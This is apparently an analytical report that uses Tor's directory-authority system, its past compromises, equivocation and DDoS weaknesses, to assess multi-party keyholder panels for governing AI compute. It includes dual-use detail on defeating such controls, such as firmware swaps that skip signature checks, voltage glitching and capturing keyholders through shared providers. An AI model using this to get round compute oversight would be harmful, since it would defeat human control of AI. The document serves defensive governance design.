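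Disclosure alone is of limited use against Tor, because a relay operator who keeps no logs can't hand over the timing of past traffic. But if police have already found a user's guard relay, as German police reportedly did in several cases, disclosure of an Internet provider's records could be enough to identify the user if they show who connected to that relay.

Laws and treaties differ on whether companies can be made to record traffic. The British agreement with the United States covers interception, but the e-Evidence Regulation does not. The American treaty with Germany allows telecommunications surveillance on request, within the limits of domestic law. The Budapest Convention provides for real-time collection of traffic data and requires its members to have the power to make companies keep the collection secret. The Inter-American Convention on mutual assistance, which has more than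 20 signatories, doesn't mention interception.

Powers to compel action also exist outside criminal law. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would give the EU emergency powers to override chipmakers' contracts, according to Tech Times. A government could use such a power without asking for any evidence.

A cryptographic key is stored data that also gives whoever has it the power to act. If an AI keyholder left an unprotected copy with a cloud company, an authority could order the company to disclose the keyholder's files and then sign approvals itself.

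## Tor's directory authorities and proposals to divide control over AI compute

Tor's directory authorities are the part of the network most like a panel of AI keyholders. They sign the list of relays that every client uses, whereas relays carry traffic and don't approve anything. Each authority has its own key, and clients accept the list only if a majority of the authorities have signed it.

Nothing to Hide's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* listed nine voting authorities on 17 October 2026.

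| Authority | Network | Country |
|---|---|---|
| bastet | Riseup | United States |
| dannenberg | Chaos Computer Club | Germany |
| dizum | Sabotage | Netherlands |
| faravahar | Hurricane Electric | United States |
| gabelmoo | German research network | Germany |
| longclaw | Koumbit | Canada |
| maatuska | DFRI, a digital-rights association | Sweden |
| moria1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States |
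| tor26 | conova | Austria |

The nine directory authorities are in nine different networks, so no single host could seize two of them. But five are in the European Union, and five signatures make a majority. EU members have separate governments, though they can increasingly send orders to companies in one another's territory.

Volunteers and small organisations run the nine authorities, three of which have kept the same identity for more than 16 years. Nothing to Hide's *View Flag Details* lists Sina Rabbani as the contact for faravahar and Peter Palfrader for tor26. Roger Dingledine, who runs moria1, wrote in the Tor Project's December 2022 post *upcoming directory authority changes* that Tor's security relies on social trust and cooperation among the operators, who used to meet at conferences.

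On 13 November, a month after that October count, the Tor Project released a version of Tor without bastet's keys because of a "potential compromise", according to *tor daemon Changelog*, an independent summary of Tor's releases. By 3 December the Tor Project's code for Arti again listed nine authorities, including a new one called sekhmet. Sekhmet has bastet's old address, so it is probably the same operation with new keys.

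### How a majority signs the list

The authorities vote every hour, in four steps of 150 seconds each:

1. Each authority sends the others its vote, a list of relays and their properties.
2. Any authority that is missing a vote asks the others for a copy.
3. Each authority combines the votes by fixed rules and sends out its signature on the result.
4. Any authority that is missing a signature asks the others for it.

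A relay gets onto the list if at least five of the nine authorities can connect to it. Each authority tests this itself, and the results differ. On 16 November, when eight authorities were voting, the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* page showed that the authority moria1 had found 8,928 relays running and another, longclaw, had found 9,436. The final list had 9,414.

Some decisions need fewer than five authorities. Under the Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes*, a relay's bandwidth figure is the median of the authorities' measurements, provided at least three have measured it. Seven authorities measured bandwidth in October, so four of them together could have set the figure for any relay that all seven had measured. Since clients favour fast relays, those four could have steered traffic towards relays of their choice.

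### What a captured majority could do

arma (2014), in *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network*, warned on 19 December that somebody might seize the authorities' servers within days. (arma is Dingledine's username.) The Tor Project protected its source and knew little more than it published. It had first planned to keep quiet and hope for the best. Nothing had happened by the end of the month, the Tor Project's *Tor Weekly News* (2014) reported. The tip may have been wrong, or the publicity may have put somebody off.

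A seizure would not have revealed what Tor users had been doing, because the authorities don't have that information. But Dingledine explained in the comments that an attacker who extracted five unexpired signing keys could invent a list of relays and point users to it. A client that accepted the list would choose its guard, middle relay and exit from the attacker's machines. The family and address-block rules would not protect the client, since the attacker could write the list to satisfy them.

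To limit this danger, each authority keeps a long-term key offline and, on its server, a signing key that expires after some months. The eight signing keys in use on 16 November were due to expire between 8 December 2026 and 21 September 2027. A thief who copied all eight that day would still have had five valid keys until 15 February. In 2022 Dingledine was unenthusiastic about the arrangement, which adds complexity and has never quite matched the problems that arise in practice.

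Intruders have broken into directory authorities before, apparently without knowing what the machines were. In January 2010 Dingledine announced that moria1 and gabelmoo, two of the seven authorities at the time, had been compromised. According to the blog post *tor infrastructure compromised upgrade now* (2010), the intruders seemed to want machines with plenty of bandwidth. moria1 got new keys again in 2022, after an intruder broke in and never realised it was an authority.

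These break-ins affected well under half of the authorities. *Mass authority migration with legacy keys* (Mathewson, 2008) addresses a larger compromise. Removing one bad authority is easy, but a serious bug in Tor, or in an operating system that most of the authorities use, could expose more than half of the keys at once. On 13 May 2008, the date of the proposal, the makers of Debian, a version of Linux, disclosed that their software had been generating keys that an attacker could guess. Tor replaced the keys of three authorities, whose owners were in different countries but had all installed the same faulty package.

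Clients must also trust whoever controls Tor's software releases. The list of authorities comes with the software, so a new release can change the list without the authorities' consent. The Tor Project removed bastet this way. Someone who slipped a change into a release could install nine false authorities without stealing any keys. In 2010 the machine that ran moria1 also hosted Tor's source code, although an audit found no malicious changes.

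### How one authority could get two lists signed

A majority rule is supposed to keep Tor safe as long as most authorities are honest. In *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2025) found that a single compromised authority can defeat this rule by equivocation, or sending different votes to different authorities.

Suppose one of the nine authorities is dishonest. It sends one vote to four of the others and a different vote to the remaining four. Each group combines the votes it has, so the two groups produce and sign slightly different lists. The dishonest authority signs both lists. Each then has five signatures, so a client would accept either.

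The reason is that two majorities can have very few members in common. If k of n members must sign, any two groups of signers share at least

2k − n

members. With five of nine, that is only one, and the attack works if that one is dishonest. With seven of nine, the two groups share at least five. If no more than two members are dishonest, at least three honest ones are in both groups, and they would refuse to sign two conflicting versions.

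A panel for AI compute would face this problem if it had to agree on a single current rule, such as how much compute a developer may use. If any five of nine keyholders could approve a limit, one dishonest keyholder could join two separate groups of four to approve contradictory limits, and the developer could load whichever one it preferred onto its chips.

### What silencing a majority could do

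An attacker who can't steal keys may still be able to stop the authorities from signing, because the vote depends on messages arriving on time. In *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the network and flooded five of the nine authorities with traffic for the first five minutes of the voting procedure, which covers its first two steps. The other four had only their own four votes, one short of the five they needed, so they produced no list.

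Clients are supposed to stop using a list three hours after the authorities create it, so an attacker who repeated this every hour could bring down the whole network. Luo and colleagues put the cost at $53.28 a month, based on the prices of commercial attack services. Part of this has already happened. In January 2021, attackers requested the relay list so often that traffic at one authority exceeded 400 megabits per second, and it could not produce a list for several hours. (In 2024 the authorities also received complaints about forged traffic.)

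Luo and colleagues designed a replacement that waits for connections to recover instead of giving up at a deadline. Their prototype worked on connections as slow as 10 megabits per second, where the existing system failed. But it tolerates only two faulty authorities out of nine, while Tor's rules are meant to tolerate four. The researchers reported the existing system's weakness to the Tor Project in December 2024 and had received no direct response when they published in September 2025.

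A higher threshold makes a panel harder to capture but easier to block. If five of nine members must approve a decision, an attacker needs five members to capture the panel and five to block it. If seven must approve, capturing the panel takes seven members but blocking it takes only three. Losing a member can also make blocking easier. When bastet left, the remaining eight authorities still needed five signatures, so an attacker could have blocked them by silencing four instead of five.

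The authorities can also disrupt the network by agreement. This happened without an attacker or a forged signature after a version released on 28 October had them require features that older clients lacked. Those clients shut down completely, and many others contacted the same servers at once. A release on 4 November withdrew the requirement.

Shared software can cause the opposite failure. In June 2026 the Tor Project fixed a bug that could crash an authority's software as it prepared its vote if a relay's published rules mentioned port 0. Relays send their descriptions to all the authorities, so in principle one such description could have crashed every authority and stopped the vote.

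### What the AI proposals would put under shared control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed requiring several parties to consent to the riskiest training runs through digital votes and vetoes. They compared this with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. A key in such a scheme would help authorise a particular use of compute. They were exploring a possible future system, which nobody had built.

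A vote like this needs a way to enforce its result. If the chips can run without the keyholders' signatures, the owner of a data centre can ignore the keyholders. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, could provide part of the enforcement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea and is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

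Each AI chip would come with a guarantee processor, which could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do, and a secure enclosure to protect it from tampering. A developer could then show that it was keeping to an agreement without revealing how it trains its models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second report, explains that this could be useful internationally because there may be no inspector whom all the parties would trust with a close view of their AI programmes. The hardware design would be open source so each party could examine it.

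If the guarantee processor's rules can change after the chips leave the factory, whoever can authorise a change controls what the chips will do. One government or company with that power could cancel everybody else's guarantees. A k-of-n threshold could prevent this by requiring several parties to sign each change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers whether the technology could support a comprehensive agreement on frontier AI, and treats international trust in the hardware as a precondition.

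FlexHEG was still a proposal when these reports appeared in 2025. The options for building it ranged from software changes on existing accelerators to custom hardware, with trade-offs between security and speed of deployment. But Tor's authorities have signed lists for years and have a public record of failures.

The effect of keyholders doing nothing depends on what their keys control. If every large training run needs their approval, no new runs can start. If the keys only authorise changes to the rules, the old rules stay in force, even if they have a dangerous gap. Permissions could also expire unless renewed, like Tor's list of relays, but then an attacker who silenced enough keyholders could shut down every chip that depends on them. Shutting down by default may be sensible for a dangerous training run, but it would be a poor choice for chips that a hospital relies on.

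### What the holders would share today

Keyholders in nine countries would still depend on a few companies. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI compute as extremely concentrated, and see this as one reason compute is a good target for regulation. A rule that a few suppliers adopt can reach most of the market. But a problem at one of those suppliers could also affect many keyholders at once and defeat the panel.

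Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the leading designs, including those of Nvidia's rivals AMD and Google. Much of the computing capacity is in the United States and belongs to a few American companies. These include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud providers, so a keyholder could easily store files with a company whose chips the panel is supposed to control.

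The most serious shared dependency is probably the firmware, the built-in software that would check the keyholders' signatures. Chips normally accept new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it. If its signature alone is still enough, the manufacturer's staff, a thief with its signing key or a government that can compel it could install a version that skips the check. The chips would then run even if all nine keyholders refused a request. Tor's authorities have the same weakness, because a software release can replace them.

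The holders would probably keep their keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. If they all bought the same model, a flaw in how it generates keys could expose all their keys, as the Debian bug did to three of Tor's authorities.

The country where the chips are located can also seize them without asking any keyholder. If the hardware resists tampering, the government may be unable to use the machines for its purpose, but an ordinary data centre offers no such protection.

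### Where the comparison with Tor fails

An adversary can expose a Tor user by watching the traffic at two relays, even if both relays work correctly. Watching two keyholders achieves much less, because the adversary needs k signatures and must either steal a key or get a keyholder to sign for each one. A carrier that can observe both ends of a fifth of Tor's circuits does not gain a fifth of a panel's approvals. The simulations and traceroutes are therefore better evidence of which organisations have wide reach than of how often a panel would fail.

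Misuse of a key is also easier to discover than traffic correlation, because a false approval has to carry signatures that identify the keys used. This helps only if the chips keep a record that outsiders can inspect. A thief may hold stolen keys for months before using them, so a clean record does not prove that the keys are safe.

Anyone can set up Tor relays, which let KAX17 run more than 900 of them. An attacker can't add keyholders this way to a panel of nine, because its size is fixed. The organisers can also interview candidates, check their finances and visit their premises, none of which a Tor client can do with a relay. But this moves some of the risk to the organisers. If one body chooses all nine keyholders, whoever controls it can fill the panel with allies who pass every check.

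A panel is also chosen once, or rarely, while Tor clients keep choosing new circuits. A 1% risk per circuit would expose about one Tor circuit in 100, whereas a 1% chance of capturing a panel would put everything it controls at risk together. Its members may also be public figures, whom an adversary can study for years. Tor's authorities already have this problem, since the software contains their names and addresses. But it is practical to protect nine people and their equipment properly, which nobody could do for 10,000 volunteers' relays.

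Keyholders' biggest advantage over relays is that they can block an action if enough of them refuse. If a relay refuses to carry traffic, the client just builds another circuit. Keyholders can also ask a court to review an order, or make a threat public, as the Tor Project did in 2014.

A person can refuse a request only if they see it before the key signs it. Tor's authorities sign a list every hour, so their servers sign automatically and the signing keys have to be online. An operator might learn of a bad signature only afterwards. Keyholders who approve a few training runs a year could keep their keys offline and take several days to review each request. If they had to approve hundreds of jobs a day, they would probably automate approval and lose most of the protection that offline keys and human review provide.

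Keyholders would also need reliable information about what they were approving. A directory authority can test a relay by connecting to it and compare its result with those of the other eight authorities. A keyholder can't test a planned training run this way. If all nine keyholders rely on the developer's own description, a convincing lie could get them all to sign, even if they are honest. Reports from the chips would be harder to fake, but then every keyholder would be trusting the same hardware.

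## Choosing AI keyholders across countries and providers

Sastry and colleagues describe AI chips that would start work only after every party had signed the job with its own key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind and finds that they share a similar goal. The organisers of such a scheme would still have to decide which people or bodies are independent enough to hold the keys. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Many of the ties between keyholders fall into these areas. Research on Tor suggests how to count such ties, but applying it to keyholders is an inference that no working panel has tested.

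### Any three of five

Suppose that five keyholders control large training runs and any three of them can authorise one. Each has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that an adversary can get their signature by theft, bribery, threats or a court order. If these risks are independent, the chances are:

- exactly three captured: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four captured: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
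- all five captured: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four people out of five, respectively. Together, the three cases give the adversary a 0.86% chance of controlling the panel.

The 10% is a guess, but Johnson and colleagues gave every network organisation the same figure in their work on trust-aware path selection, because they had no basis for rating one above another. The chance of a compromised majority depends heavily on this figure. *20,000 In League Under the Sea* suggests letting users rate organisations in words and converting the words into probabilities, such as a 15% chance of compromise for "likely trustworthy" and 2% for "surely trustworthy". An adversary would have a 2.7% chance of controlling a majority of five "likely trustworthy" keyholders, and a 0.008% chance with five "surely trustworthy" ones. Calculations like these are therefore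 more useful for comparing panels than for predicting how often one would fail.

### Keyholders who share a provider

Now suppose that three of the five keep a usable copy of their key with the same cloud company, and that an adversary has a 5% chance of capturing the company. That would be enough to control the panel. If the company stays safe, the original risk remains:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 5.8%

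The common-cause formula applies here too, with the company as the common cause. Sharing the company raises the overall risk to 5.8%, as would doubling every keyholder's own risk from 10% to 20%.

If only two keyholders use the company, capturing it yields two keys, and the adversary needs a third from somebody else. The chance that at least one of the other three is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so the total is:

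0.05 × 0.271 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 2.2%

These two cases understate the risk to the keyholders outside the shared company, because they assume that those people depend on no provider. The next table assumes that all five keyholders use a provider and that each provider has its own 5% chance of capture.

| How the five keyholders are spread | Chance of a captured majority |
|---|---|
| All five with one provider | 5.8% |
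| Three with one provider, two with another | 7.1% |
| Three with one provider, the other two with one each | 6.3% |
| Two with one provider, two with another, one with a third | 4.1% |
| Five separate providers | 2.4% |

If all five keyholders share a provider, moving two of them to other providers makes the panel less safe. The original provider still has three keys, and each new provider gives the adversary another provider to attack. Spreading keyholders out reduces the risk only once no provider has three of them.

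### Five countries, two authorities

Governments can be counted the same way, except that states able to compel one another's companies count as one bloc. Suppose a panel has one keyholder in each of five countries, and each keyholder stores a copy of their key with a different local company. Suppose also that the two companies outside the European Union do no business there, and that only the companies with American owners are subject to American orders.

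| Keyholder's country | Company's owner | An EU authority can order the company to hand over data | An American authority can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | German | yes | no |
| Netherlands | American | yes | yes |
| Sweden | Swedish | yes | no |
| Canada | American | no | yes |
| Japan | American | no | yes |

The keyholders are all in different countries, and no company has more than one key. Yet a single EU prosecutor could, in principle, obtain three keys through the e-Evidence Regulation. American authorities could obtain three through the CLOUD Act, although nobody on the panel lives in the United States.

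If each of these two blocs has an independent 5% chance of using its power against the panel, the total risk is 10.5%, or 12 times the original 0.86%. The Dutch keyholder alone could cut this to 3.6% by keeping the key only on a device at home, because each bloc could then obtain only two keys from companies. If all five keyholders did the same, the blocs could get no keys from companies and would have to go after the keyholders themselves.

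Local authorities with a warrant can still search a device at home, and treaty partners can ask them to do so. Treaty requests are slower than direct orders and easier to refuse, so it would be reasonable to treat the EU as one bloc for keys that companies store, but as separate countries for keys that never leave their holders.

### Too few left to approve

A panel also fails if it can't act when it should. With three signatures required out of five, losing three keyholders stops every approval. So if a single provider has three keyholders, anyone who controls it can authorise anything, and anyone who shuts it down can block everything. If each keyholder is independently unavailable 10% of the time, the chance of a blocked panel is also 0.86%.

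The chance of losing a keyholder is probably higher than the chance of capturing one. An adversary needs a working key or a cooperative person to obtain a signature, but can prevent one by detaining the keyholder, cutting off their Internet connection or destroying their device. Keyholders can also be lost without any adversary, through illness, resignation or forgotten passwords.

Requiring more signatures reduces the risk from capture but increases the risk from loss. The last column of this table gives the largest number of keyholders who can share a dependency without its capture or loss alone deciding the outcome.

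| Signatures required out of five | Chance of capture | Chance of blocking | Most keyholders who can safely share a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | none |

For a panel of n keyholders that requires k signatures, the last column is the smaller of k − 1 and n − k. If at most k − 1 keyholders share a dependency, capturing it does not yield enough signatures for an approval. If at most n − k share it, enough keyholders remain to approve when it is lost.

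Even a panel that stays within the limit can be left with no spare keyholders after losing a provider. If a provider with two of the five keyholders goes offline, the remaining three must all sign, so any one of them can block the signature by refusing. If each has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, there is a 27% chance that at least one is.

Requiring every party to sign carries the lowest risk of capture, but Sastry and colleagues warn that it could give enormous power to everyone with a veto. A keyholder could demand money or political concessions for a signature that no one else can supply. But a powerful state may refuse to join a panel that can outvote it. A compromise might be to require four signatures for a new permission but only three to renew an existing one. This makes a deadlock less damaging, though it also lets a smaller group keep renewing an outdated permission.

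### Rules for choosing the people

A cap on shared dependencies has the best support. For each candidate, the organisers would record the employer, the funders, the company that stores the key, the maker of the signing device, the owners of all these companies and the governments that can compel them. On a three-of-five panel, no name should appear in more than two members' records. No single recorded dependency could then give an attacker a majority, however likely it is to be captured. Tor's traceroutes and the October 2026 hijack show that relays with separate operators can still be exposed to the same party. How often a keyholder's provider would fail is unknown.

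The cap works only if the records are accurate, and an adversary's candidate won't declare their ties honestly. KAX17's undeclared relays are strong evidence against relying on declarations alone. There is less evidence that checks would find every undeclared tie, since outsiders discovered much of KAX17 before the Tor Project acted. But there are few enough keyholders to investigate each one properly. The organisers could confirm each tie with the other party to it, just as Tor treated two relays as family only if each listed the other.

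Choosing five keyholders with no known shared provider would also help. A provider would then need hidden ties to two more keyholders to gain a majority, rather than the one it would need if it were already known to serve two.

Moderate evidence supports checking owners and treaties. The legal powers already exist, and *20,000 In League Under the Sea* found that treaty partners greatly extended the reach of its strongest hypothetical state. But that study measured who could watch traffic, and nobody has counted how often governments use such powers to make people in several countries sign something. The checks also need repeating, because companies change owners and suppliers.

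An adversary can also exploit published criteria by preparing candidates that fit them, as Wan and colleagues showed with relays. The evidence is strong in simulation, but Tor never adopted the rules they attacked, so there is no record of anyone trying this on real users. A cap is fairly safe to publish, but a seat reserved for an unusual country is risky. If the seat has one honest candidate and the adversary adds one of its own, a random choice gives the adversary a 50% chance of getting the seat. With 19 honest candidates, the chance would be 5%.

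One seat can be at high risk even if the panel's average risk is low. Wan and colleagues define security by the user location most vulnerable to attack, because a good average may hide badly exposed users. Organisers who followed this approach would look first at the seat with the fewest qualified candidates, and perhaps leave it open to candidates from other countries until more came forward.

The evidence for favouring people with a long record of service is weak. Both *20,000 In League Under the Sea* and Johnson and colleagues assume that long-running relays are safer, partly because experienced operators are harder to hack, but neither measured this. Both also acknowledge that a persistent, well-funded adversary could earn the same trust, and KAX17's years of service suggest that some would take the time to do so.

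### A fixed panel or a fresh draw

Instead of appointing five people for years, the organisers could draw five by lot for each decision. Suppose that the pool is large and an adversary has captured 10% of it. Each draw then has the familiar 0.86% chance of producing a captured majority, and over 100 draws the chance that this happens at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.0086)¹⁰⁰ = 58%

A fixed panel chosen from the same pool has only a 0.86% chance of being captured from the start, however many decisions it makes. *Better guard rotation parameters* (Dingledine, 2011) makes the same argument for keeping the same Tor guard.

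On average, the adversary controls the same share of decisions, slightly under one in 100, whether the panel is fixed or drawn by lot. With a fixed panel it usually controls none and occasionally controls them all, while with drawing by lot it is likely to control a few isolated decisions. The fixed panel is better if one bad approval could be catastrophic, and the draw is better if the main danger is lasting control.

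The 58% chance also depends on the size of the pool. With exactly five captured people among 50, the chance over 100 draws is 38%, and with three among 30 it is 22%, because drawing one captured person from a small pool leaves noticeably fewer for the other seats.

This comparison assumes that the adversary stops trying to capture keyholders once the panel is in place. But a fixed panel gives it years to learn whom each member loves, fears or owes money to. Suppose that each year it has a 5% or 10% chance of capturing each keyholder it doesn't already control, and that captured keyholders stay captured. The alternative is ten fresh draws a year from a large pool in which the captured share stays at 10%.

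| Years | Fixed panel, 5% a year | Fixed panel, 10% a year | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 17% | 44% | 35% |
| 10 | 43% | 82% | 58% |

Each figure is the chance that the adversary has had a majority at least once. The fixed panel does better against the slower adversary throughout the ten years, but loses its advantage against the faster one after about three years. These rates are invented, but they show that a fixed panel needs an end date, and that the right date depends on how quickly an adversary can compromise keyholders whose identities it knows.

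Tor's developers have argued over the same trade-off. In 2014, Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues proposed in *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)* that clients keep one guard for nine months. They cited a simulation by Elahi and others in which a hostile guard joined the network after all clients had chosen their guards. The hostile guard was used by 10% of clients within eight months if they replaced guards only when they had to, and by 14% within three months if they replaced them regularly.

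They also acknowledged that replacing guards helps people who are stuck with a hostile one, provided those people still have something to hide. *Forming Guard Sets using AS Relationships* (2017) reports that Elahi's study had found this benefit too. Replacing keyholders would help a panel less if the adversary had already obtained an approval that nobody can reverse, such as permission to train a model whose weights then leak.

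*Guard Sets for Onion Routing* (Hayes and Danezis, 2015) showed that a single long-term guard would be best if the network never changed and no relay ever failed. But in data from 2013, Dingledine and colleagues found that only 40% to 50% of guards were still available six or nine months after a client chose them. Keyholders should last longer, but some will die, resign or lose elections. Even a fixed panel will therefore need replacements, and each one gives the adversary another chance to place an ally.

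The opposing worry in Tor was coercion. In the 2015 ticket *Raise our guard rotation period*, asn reported that a colleague thought keeping guards for nine months would make certain attacks much more plausible, especially against onion services, whose guards were easy to discover. asn agreed that Tor should fix those attacks first. *The move to a single guard node* (Kadianakis and Hopper, 2014), the formal version of the plan, is now marked as only partly implemented. The Tor Project's *Tor Vanguards Specification* adds that an attacker who knows the guard doesn't always have to approach it, because people have identified users by buying commercial records of network traffic. Keyholders whose names are public would be exposed to similar research.

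The vanguards that protect onion services have two layers of relays, one replaced slowly and the other quickly. According to the Tor Project's *Full Vanguards* specification, the slow layer is meant to resist attackers who plant relays. An attacker with 1% of the network would need 2.2 years for an even chance of getting into the second position, and one with 10% would need 90 days. The fast layer is meant to resist coercion, because an attacker who identifies a third-position relay probably won't have time to coerce its operator before the relay is replaced.

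Short terms can make coercion less effective, as an earlier design shows. In *Defending Against Guard Discovery Attacks using Vanguards*, Kadianakis and Perry (2015) proposed keeping second-position relays for about 11 days on average. They calculated a 64% chance that such a relay would be out of use within ten days of the attacker identifying it. Ten days is also the normal deadline for an e-Evidence order, so most such orders would have been too late to help the attacker.

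AI organisers could borrow the combination by requiring two approvals, one from a standing panel of five and another from five people drawn by lot shortly before each decision. The standing panel would be hard to infiltrate, and an adversary would have little time to coerce the people drawn by lot. Against the slower adversary in the table, the chance that both groups are captured for the same decision at least once in ten years would be about 12%, compared with 43% for the fixed panel alone and 58% for the draws alone. However, either group could block a decision, so the chance of a deadlock would roughly double. The benefit would disappear if the people in the pool stored their keys with the same companies as the standing panel.

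### When there are no independent candidates

With a cap of two per supplier, five keyholders need at least three independent suppliers at every layer. A panel of nine that requires five signatures also needs three, because it can have at most four people per supplier. Some layers may not have that many suppliers. Three American cloud companies would satisfy a cap on companies but break a cap on owners' countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts American control of global AI compute at about 75%, which leaves few candidates who know the industry well and have no ties to American firms.

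Strict rules could therefore produce a panel whose members are independent but don't understand what they are signing. Sastry and colleagues stress that people with votes or vetoes need to know the relevant features of a training run. One remedy is to relax the rules for the layers that matter least. A past grant from an American foundation is a weaker tie than a key stored in an American company's data centre, and keeping keys offline would remove the cloud layer.

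No choice of keyholders can remove the risk from shared chips and firmware. If there is a 1% chance that someone misuses the chip maker's signing key to switch off the signature check, the risk to the original panel rises from 0.86% to 1.8%. Even with five incorruptible keyholders, the risk would still be 1%. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that firmware changes would probably need substantial help from chip designers, so the companies best placed to build the check would also be well placed to defeat it.

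The same paper suggests fitting each device with guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing their answers. With three processors and a two-thirds vote, an adversary would have to compromise two. If each had an independent 1% risk, the chance of that would be about 0.03%. This applies the three-supplier rule to the hardware instead of the people. The paper notes one drawback: a single compromised processor might be used to sabotage the chip.

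Whoever has the chips can also attack them physically. A brief, well-timed change in voltage during a signature check can make an unprotected device accept unauthorised firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the gap between existing commercial protections and ones that could withstand a state with physical access is narrowing but still substantial. Until the gap closes, a keyholder panel is better suited to restrain a company under inspection than to restrain a government with its own data centres.

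Another objection is that choosing keyholders from more countries lets more governments pressure a keyholder. Tor users who travel are a loose parallel. Wails and colleagues found that a given large network had a more than 25% chance of being able to see the connection to the guard for users who had been to 14 or more countries, nearly nine times the chance for users who had stayed in one. The comparison is imperfect because a single network on a traveller's route can expose that connection, whereas an adversary needs several keyholders to control a panel.

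For panels, the objection holds for some harms but not others. If the risks to each keyholder are independent, expanding from five keyholders with three signatures required to nine with five required cuts the chance that enough are captured to sign from 0.86% to 0.09%. But the chance that at least one is captured rises from 41% to 61%. A single captured keyholder can leak a developer's plans, and can block every decision if each keyholder has a veto.

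Delay follows the same pattern. If each keyholder has an 80% chance of answering within a week, at least three of five will do so 94% of the time, and at least five of nine 98% of the time. All five will answer within a week only 33% of the time, and all nine only 13%. Adding countries therefore slows a panel down mainly when all of them have to agree.
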